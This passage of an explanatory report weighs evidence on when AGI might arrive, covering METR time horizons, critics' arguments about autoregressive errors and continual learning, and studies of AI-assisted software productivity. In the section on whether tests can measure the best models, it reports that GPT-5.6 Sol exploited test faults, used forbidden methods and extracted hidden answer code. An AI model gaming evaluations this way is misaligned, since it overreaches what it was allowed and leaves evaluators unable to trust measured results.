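GPT-6 Astra is a check on these rates. If a working week is 40 hours, doubling every four months puts a 40-hour horizon in early September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. Doubling every 207 days would have put it around the end of January 2027. The check is only rough because METR had changed its tasks in between.

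All these dates assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate and that 12 hours is the right starting point. The starting point has a limited effect. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, the date at the four-month rate moves from May to October 2027. Even if METR's measurements were ten times too high for every model, the growth rate would be the same, and correcting them would add only 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the four-month rate. Kwa and colleagues similarly say they trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon.

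An error in the slope throws off the projected dates much more, and the slope depends on causes that may not last. Part of the acceleration since 2024 probably came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Developers could expand this training quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power, but once that share is large, the training can grow only as fast as their total spending. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's line to tasks that take a working month and a working year, therefore presents its dates as conditional on the trend continuing, not as a forecast of when AI will replace existing products.

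People who expect AGI soon reply that AI now helps develop AI, which could sustain or speed up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lends this some support, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae, but said it was not confident about this.

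### Can the tests still measure the best models?

METR can measure a model's horizon only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. Its enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even this suite was nearly too easy for the best models. METR now warns that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, a limit that Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote about Claude Opus 4.6. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

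Cheating can affect horizon estimates even more than noise does. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months from June 2026, the lowest estimate reaches a month in October 2027, while the highest was already past a month when METR ran the tests. METR considered none of these figures robust. Other evidence suggested to METR that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes the highest estimate hard to believe.

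The human times have problems too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. He thinks the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested a narrower point, METR's assumption that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for an AI. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises almost steadily. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

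GPT-4's 3.5 minutes falls within the flat stretch, so part of the 200-fold growth since then was easier to achieve than it looks. This does little to weaken the more recent trend, because GPT-5 and its successors are well past 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth has been exponential.

METR's November update added much longer tasks, which should help the tests measure more capable models. It also added tasks that are hard to score automatically, and the models did much worse on those.

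### Tidy tests and messy work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and are scored by a program. Much real work involves other people, changing goals and results that are hard to judge. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be scored automatically. The tests may therefore have measured AI on the kind of task where developers were improving it fastest.

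Kwa and colleagues looked for this effect by rating their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. That is fairly good evidence for the trend, although even the messier tasks had automatic scoring. They also tested models on real changes to METR's software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to make these changes than the people who maintained the code, and the models performed about as expected from the contractors' times. A 12-hour horizon may therefore correspond to only an hour or two of work for someone who knows the project.

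The judgment tasks in the November update are a more direct test. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are single results that don't show how fast models are improving at such work, but they count against the premise that little distance remains. METR's experiment with budgets instead of time also counts against it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that when trying to speed up the training of a small language model, the best agents gave better value than people only on budgets up to about $3,300.

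In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with AI companies' own records of real tasks. After allowing for faulty tools and ambiguous requests, he puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extending METR's chart gives estimates 41 and 33 times higher. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. The slower growth is a more serious objection than the gap because it casts doubt on the trend's slope.

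OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could manage at those success rates had therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. OpenAI estimated these rates itself, and its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

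On these figures, OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of between two and three hours in October, a little over six doublings short of a month of real work. They would reach a month in late 2028 at four months per doubling, or early 2030 at 207 days. If the starting point is Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes, the same rates give late 2029 and early 2032. All but the last of these dates fall within five years, so a month-long horizon could still be near even if there is a large gap between tests and real work. That would no longer hold if growth at high reliability stayed as slow as Naam thinks.

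A month-long horizon alone would not be AGI. Kwa and colleagues stress that their forecast covers software and research tasks, not everything a knowledgeable person could do in a month. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other areas, such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Where the horizon is a hundred times shorter, reaching a month would take 6.6 more doublings, or more than two years at the four-month rate. These measurements also don't show whether a system can keep what it learns from one job to the next.

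Many who expect AGI soon answer that software and research are the abilities that matter first, because an AI that could do AI research might find ways to develop the others. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives a little under even odds that an AI able to fully automate AI research will exist in 2027. He thinks planners should prepare for that, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

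## The case that language models will not become AGI

Some researchers think language models lack something essential, and progress on software tasks will not make up for it. They disagree about what is missing. The linguist Emily Bender thinks it is meaning. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks it is a model of the physical world. Marcus thinks it is explicit symbols, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks it is the ability to keep learning from experience. It matters which of them is right, because some of these gaps would be much easier to fill than others.

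### Form without meaning

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender, Gebru and colleagues published in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. ("Stochastic" means governed partly by chance.) They described a language model as a system for "stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". The paper is mainly about harms, such as energy use, hidden biases and deception, and does not forecast when AGI might arrive.

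Others have since made it part of the case against AGI. A person connects the word "newspaper" to things they have held and read, while a model trained only on text connects it only to other words, so fluent writing is no sign of understanding. In one test, GPT-4 received a sentence about a favourite newspaper that got wet and fell off a table, then another saying that the favourite newspaper had fired its editor. It answered that "the wet newspaper" could replace "my favorite newspaper" in the second sentence, although that sentence refers to the publisher rather than a printed copy.

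Researchers have tested the claim by looking inside models. One team trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. When the researchers altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, so the model was evidently using the representation. Another team found something similar in a model trained on short computer programs. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming verse, represented a rhyming word internally before it began the line.

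These results are good evidence that predicting a sequence can produce more than surface statistics, but weaker evidence that language models understand the world. A list of Othello moves determines the state of a 64-square board, whereas text leaves out most of what happens in the world. Models can also score well on a language test by picking up accidental patterns in its questions.

If understanding a word requires experience of the thing it refers to, a model trained only on text can't understand words, whatever representations it forms. But a system might do most economically valuable work, and so be AGI by OpenAI's definition, without understanding. The parrot argument counts against near-term AGI only if the lack of meaning causes failures that further training can't remove, and it is hard to tell from the argument which failures those would be.

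### LeCun's world models

LeCun accepts that models learn something from text but thinks text contains too little information. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared a large model's training data with what a child sees. The model is trained on about 10¹³ tokens of roughly two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps 20 million bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times the model's total. Much of what the child learns about objects is also too obvious for anyone to write down.

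The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because one second of vision is much like the next, while text is highly condensed. People born blind take in far less data and still learn to reason about the physical world. A better argument is that the child can act and see what happens, which reading doesn't allow.

LeCun proposes a "world model", which CNIL's *From language models to world models* explains should let a system envisage possible future states of the world. To plan, the system would take in the current situation, consider a series of actions, predict the result of each and compare the final state with its goal. It would repeat this for many series and carry out the best one. The predictions would be abstract. If someone pushes a cup off a table, the system needs to predict that it will fall and probably break, but not where every splinter will land.

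To build this, LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI, in Paris. The company wants its systems to understand physics and have a lasting memory, according to Smith (2025), and it intends to publish research, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported in March that investors had put in $1.03 billion, valuing the company at $3.5 billion before the new money. AMI was then less than three months old and had not yet demonstrated the technology it was promising, so the funding is better evidence of LeCun's reputation than of his method. More convincing evidence for the method would be a robot that plans unfamiliar physical tasks much better with a world model than with an adapted language model.

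Language models have been improving at robotics. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%, and thezvi takes this as a sign that general methods are quickly winning in robotics too. A single benchmark on which the best model still scores below 50% does not establish that. But LeCun's objection to text also applies less directly to current models than to GPT-3, since developers now train many of them on images as well.

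### Do errors compound?

LeCun's other argument is mathematical. Language models are called autoregressive because each token they produce depends on the ones before it. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and nothing can undo them, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun showed this formula on a slide at a New York University seminar, according to PPC Land. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct.

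| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

In a thread that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. That is true on his assumptions, but it doesn't follow that language models are "doomed", as he has put it. The chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/e steps, so halving e doubles the length of answer a model can manage. If developers keep halving e at regular intervals, that length grows exponentially, as METR's time horizons have done. The formula would set a fixed limit only if e stopped falling.

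Errors did build up in some earlier models. A model learns from text that people wrote, but when it answers, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the effect and found that errors accumulated as the output got longer. It is more doubtful that the errors are independent. LeCun himself conceded in the 2024 interview that this was a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

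### Ord's half-life model

Time horizons make it possible to test the idea on whole tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

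The 80% horizon is the t for which 2^(−t/h) = 0.8, where h is the 50% horizon, so t = h × ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32h. On this model the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

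Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, fits a constant failure rate much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 289 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Similarly, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at 27 minutes should succeed only 9% of the time at 289 minutes. Opus 4.5 succeeded about 50% of the time, far more often than if errors simply compounded at the rate implied by its record on short tasks.

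One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. It may have got past the hardest part, or it may be finding and repairing its mistakes. In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

When k is 1, the risk of failure is constant, as in Ord's model, and when k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. This convinced Ord, who gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He noted that k was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people, so people succeed more often on very long tasks than agents with the same 50% horizon. He also noted that k had barely changed over the years. Newer models failed less often at every length of task, but the way their success rate declined with length had not become more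 like people's.

### Why the ratio is hard to interpret

Some of the departure from Ord's model probably comes from how METR fits its curve. The curve allows for almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few failures on them flatten the whole curve. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR (2026) tested the size of this effect by counting every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon therefore rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.2, although the results on longer tasks did not change.

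A mixture of easy and hard tasks can have the same effect, as Ord had warned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 50 minutes on half of the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. Its failure rate is constant within each task, but its average success rate across the tasks falls to 80% at 34 minutes and to 50% at 162 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. An analyst who saw only the average might conclude that the agent gets more reliable as it works.

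Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. Whenever METR's curve gives a ratio of 0.25 or less, a suitable mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could have produced it, but so could a rising or falling failure rate.

If a model's failure rate stays constant during a task, the model should be as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. Zhao looked at repeated runs of the same tasks and found that the leading models succeeded both times more often than a constant rate implies. This gave no sign that the risk of failure falls during a task, and some sign that it rises. But the evidence that it rises disappeared in METR's newer data when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. It also depends on assumptions that the data can't verify. The paper is a preprint, and Zhao reports having AI assistants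 do much of the mathematics and then checking it.

A simpler figure, which Zhao takes from Nguyen and Fithian, bears more directly on LeCun's argument. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed, whereas independent runs would be expected to agree only about 60% of the time. If random slips caused most failures, the same agent would more often fail a task once and complete it on the next attempt. Whether the agent can do a given task seems to matter more than how many steps the task has. The ratio of 0.09 is therefore good evidence against a single error rate for all tasks, but it does little to show that agents recover from their mistakes.

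### How self-correction changes the sum

Recovery would make a large difference to LeCun's formula. Suppose a model notices and repairs a share r of its errors. The rate of errors that do lasting damage is then e(1 − r), and

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With e at 1%, raising r from 0 to 90% increases the chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. The chance still declines exponentially as steps are added, but it takes ten times as many steps to fall by the same amount. At r = 99%, it takes a hundred times as many.

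There is some evidence that models correct their own mistakes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes correction in the middle of an answer as routine, and METR found that o1 was much less likely than GPT-4 to repeat an action that had already failed. The paper also disputes that every token carries the same risk of error, since most tokens are nearly certain once the model has made a few important choices. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has 10 key tokens with a 1% error rate and the rest have a 0.001% error rate, it is correct about 90% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate.

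Whether errors are final depends on the task. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives its limits from the assumption that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable if every token counts, but much less so for a reasoning model, which only has to get the final answer right and can detect a wrong step and start again. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues instead that a model cannot roll back an early mistake by itself, and proposes training it to erase faulty steps. Errors are final when an agent deletes a client's files or sends an email to the wrong person.

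A reliable checker helps even more. If one attempt succeeds 37% of the time and a program can recognise a correct result, five independent attempts will include a success about 90% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but asks whether the errors of such systems are independent and unrecoverable, as the argument assumes. That assumption probably fails where checkers exist, as in mathematics and much programming. LeCun's argument is stronger for work that no program can check.

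Some critics think compounding errors are not the main problem. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that LeCun's argument is about how a model fails to carry out a plan, and doesn't address whether a model trained to predict the next token learns to plan in the first place.

### Marcus and explicit symbols

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued since 1998 that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and become unreliable on cases that don't. In his classic example, a small network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, it still tends to put 0 at the end. A person would see that the output equals the input and apply this to any number. That rule contains a variable, a placeholder that can stand for anything. Marcus thinks reliable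 reasoning needs machinery that stores such rules and applies them explicitly, as an ordinary computer program does.

In a keynote at the Royal Society in October 2025, he described language models as "deeply flawed imitators", R&D World reports. He gave examples of AI systems that draw five hands when asked for three, or produce wiring diagrams that might kill someone. He thinks predicting sequences is only one of the things a mind does. He favours hybrid systems with different parts for different jobs, and thinks AGI may not be the right goal for now. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of molecules.

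Unlike Marcus, LeCun has argued, with the philosopher Jacob Browning, that symbolic reasoning can emerge within a neural network, so nobody needs to build it in. Models that write and run programs make the dispute less important in practice. Asked to multiply two 50-digit numbers, such a model can write a short program that works whatever the digits are. Marcus could reasonably call this the hybrid he was asking for. But writing programs helps only with problems that the model can state precisely.

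The agreement between repeated runs fits Marcus's view better than LeCun's, since an agent that fails a task every time probably lacks something it needs. But the missing ability may be specific, and training may supply it. Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one of METR's machine-learning research tasks. Its successor, released about three months later, succeeded every time, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the suite's public tasks. Astra also scored highly on the ARC puzzles, which their designers intended to be unlike anything in the training data. Both results count against the idea that models can't handle new problems, but they don't show that models handle new problems as reliably as people do.

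### Learning after training

Sutton is best known outside his field for "The Bitter Lesson", an essay arguing that general methods using ever more computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. Supporters of large language models often cite it, so it was a surprise when he publicly sided with Marcus on the models' limitations. Marcus relishes this, according to R&D World. Sutton's reasons differ from Marcus's. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that language models imitate what people have written instead of trying things and learning from the results. He wants agents that have goals and never stop learning.

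Patel has a more practical version of the objection. Human workers are valuable largely because they improve over months in a job, but a language model forgets each session. Patel compares this to learning the saxophone. A child learns by playing a note, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student got one attempt and then left, and the next student started by reading notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, but it is roughly how people have to teach a language model. Patel thinks this barrier can be overcome, but that doing so will probably take years.

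The objection is weaker against reasoning models, which do learn from trial and error, but only before release.

Continual learning is difficult because the same parameters store old and new knowledge, so training a model on a new task can damage what it already knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 a team at MIT had a model write its own training examples from new text and then train on them. The model retained some of the new facts, but repeated updates eroded earlier ones. A company that let each customer's copy learn separately would also have to check that every copy was still safe.

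In 2026, developers mostly work around the problem. Models can take in very long inputs, and some products save notes from one conversation to the next. These notes can also make answers worse. One user quoted by thezvi suspected that Astra did better on some open-ended questions because it was "unencumbered by Claude's memory". Frequent releases are another substitute. GPT-6.2, for example, came out about ten weeks after GPT-6. A new release can include what the developer has learned from all its customers, but usually not how one particular office likes its accounts done.

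How much this gap matters depends on how far good notes can replace real learning. A useful test would be whether an agent does its hundredth job for a client better than its first.

### What the critics predicted

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Models of the GPT-4 generation answered such questions correctly |
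| LeCun, 2023: compounding errors doom autoregressive models | METR's 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but slips on easy tasks persisted |
| Marcus, 2022: scaling will not solve the core problems | Pretraining alone did not make GPT-4 good at contest programming, but a further stage of training did; unreliability remains |
| Marcus, before August 2025: GPT-5 will be underwhelming | GPT-5 met considerable backlash at launch, according to R&D World, though its time horizon was the longest METR had then measured |
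| Sutton and Patel, 2025: language models will not learn on the job as people do | Largely right so far, although saved notes cover part of the gap |

Critics have been most accurate in predicting that models would remain uneven and unreliable, and least accurate in naming particular tasks that language models would never manage. Brockman, OpenAI's president, largely agrees that models are uneven and unreliable. He told an interviewer in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived, but that the technology was "very jagged" and still struggled with some very basic tasks. The argument that language models lack something essential is therefore a weak reason to rule out any one ability, but a somewhat better reason to doubt that all the abilities AGI requires will arrive together.

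## The case that arrival will be gradual

Some researchers expect language models to keep improving but think no particular date will mark the arrival of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who questioned GPT-4's exam results, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, at a pace that depends more on its users than on its developers.

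### Four stages, each with its own speed

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a later companion to the essay, describes "a long causal chain" between a more capable model and its effects on society. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) divides the chain into four stages. First, developers find better methods, such as improved language models. Second, companies use these methods to build products, such as coding agents. Third, people start using the products and learn by trial and error what they are good for. Fourth, in a stage he calls adaptation, organisations change their structure, training and rules to suit the technology.

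Better models can come out every few months, but hospitals and legislatures can't change their rules that quickly. Poor reliability also delays products, as does professional knowledge that nobody has written down. Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software.

His main precedent is the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric one, which did not work well. It took about 40 years to develop a better arrangement, with power wherever it was needed and the building laid out around an assembly line.

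The comparison probably exaggerates the early delay, because AI reaches workers through computers they already have. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces of coding agents in 129,134 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It estimated that 16% to 23% of the projects had adopted agents, which were then only a few months old. But these figures measure early adoption, whereas the 40 years in Narayanan's precedent were spent redesigning factories.

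### Why AGI would not be a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had gone off, and it soon changed world politics. They argue that an announcement of AGI would be less clear and less consequential. If OpenAI improved o3 until it always found the right web page and could run any program it downloaded, the model would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess engine, and it might well meet some definitions of AGI. But they would still expect it to fail badly at many real-world tasks.

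They also argue that OpenAI's definition of AGI, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world rather than the system. Whether an AI can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people, and no laboratory test can settle that. The objection is strong for medicine but weaker for work such as translation, where a client can compare two texts.

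AGI could arrive soon even without a clear threshold. If AI went from handling a tenth of intellectual work to nearly all of it between 2027 and 2030, AGI would have arrived in the near term, though no single day would mark its arrival. The case for a slow arrival therefore depends on how long the four stages take.

Narayanan distinguishes humanlike AI from AI that transforms the economy. He thinks humanlike AI is a very long way off, partly because models lack human creativity. But he thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if nobody released a better one, and in that sense he agrees with people who say AGI is already here.

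### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, said AGI was about ten years away in a 2025 interview with Patel, *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. Like Patel, he thinks agents need to keep learning on the job. He also stresses reliability. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three, and he says each nine takes the same amount of work. In about five years at Tesla, he saw the company get through two or three nines.

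At that pace, each additional nine takes between 1.7 and 2.5 years. Taking an agent from 90% reliability to 99.999% adds four nines and would take 7 to 10 years. But reaching 99% would take only about two years, and much office work can tolerate one failure in a hundred if someone checks the results. Progress may also be faster than with cars, because a failed test of a coding agent rarely endangers anyone. Karpathy's argument therefore applies best to work where mistakes are serious and hard to catch.

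Narayanan's team has measured reliability separately from accuracy, using 10 to 12 metrics, including whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task and whether it can tell that it has failed. Among models released over about two years, accuracy rose steeply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. The distinction matters because a company could use an agent with 70% accuracy if it succeeded every time on 70% of tasks, but an agent that failed unpredictably 30% of the time on every task would be nearly useless without supervision. On METR's tasks, repeated runs usually had the same result, so the failures there were mostly predictable.

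### When programmers write code faster

Software is a good place to test the gradual view, because programmers took up AI early and face few regulations. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for checking, and merging adds it to the main program.

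Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this rise was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. The control group was coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase. Two other methods gave only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The pull requests also got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

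Human review did not keep pace. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while its reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed, a crude measure of quality, did not rise, which suggests that the company relieved part of its bottleneck in less than a year. He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for the industry, because this company was keen on AI and set no limits on its use.

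*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looks at whether more code leads to more finished software. It compares GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people.

| Output per developer | Level after adopting AI tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
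| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The best-known comparison, 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, is slightly unfair. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases. Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces. New apps became more common overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had not yet found them.

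### How the slower steps limit the whole

In his keynote, Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging were "maybe one-third" of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to answer for it. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) call this division of work a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" and say that AI compresses only the middle part, execution.

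Suppose a project takes 30 days, including 10 days of coding. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes 3.6 days and the project 23.6. The team can then finish 30/23.6 = 1.27 times as many projects. In general, if a step takes up a share f of the time and becomes s times as fast, total output is multiplied by

G = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. In the table, f stays at one-third.

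| Coding | All other work | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times as fast | unchanged | 1.27 times |
| 10 times as fast | unchanged | 1.43 times |
| instant | unchanged | 1.50 times |
| 2.8 times as fast | takes 10% longer | 1.17 times |
| 2.8 times as fast | twice as fast | 2.21 times |

The first result, a 27% gain, is close to the 30% rise in releases. The match is partly luck, since one-third is a rough guess at coding's share of the work and commits are a poor measure of coding speed. But the calculation shows why better coding alone brings diminishing returns. Once coding is 2.8 times as fast, making it instant would add only 18% to output, while doubling the speed of everything else would add 74%.

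Demirer and colleagues model a tighter bottleneck. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25. A value below 1 means that more code does little to make up for a lack of human effort. If that effort stays fixed, even unlimited code can multiply the next stage's output by at most

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ is how heavily the stage initially depends on code. When θ is one-half, the limit is 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. Amdahl's law with f at one-half gives a higher limit of 2, because it assumes that people can move the time they save to the other steps.

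Neither limit applies if AI takes over the other steps too. The company that He and colleagues studied had already begun handing code review to AI, and Demirer and colleagues expect that better models could ease the bottleneck.

### Slow institutions or limited systems?

Across the wider economy, gains are harder to find. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of firms reported any effect on profit, no higher than before. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take more than four and a half years to reach half. The share is also a poor measure of how much AI each firm uses.

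People who expect AGI soon reply that such figures measure how quickly institutions adopt AI, not what AI can do. A system could match people at most intellectual tasks in 2028, and so be AGI by the cognitive definition, while most firms were still using it to draft letters. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this because their claim is mainly about AI's effects, so the disagreement is partly about what "arrival" means.

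The electric factory may also be a poor guide to AGI. Factories had to reorganise around the motor because it couldn't adapt to them. A system that matched human workers could learn an office's procedures as a new employee does. If so, slow adoption today shows that current systems fall short of AGI, but not that AGI would spread slowly. Narayanan doubts that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. He points out that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, yet their employment has grown. But the AI that radiologists use does only part of their job, so their experience is weak evidence about a system that could do all of it.

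The leading AI companies' sales have multiplied since 2024, which is also hard to reconcile with a technology that takes decades to matter. Customers evidently value these tools, but revenue can grow much faster than the amount of work the tools do. At the company studied by He and colleagues, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

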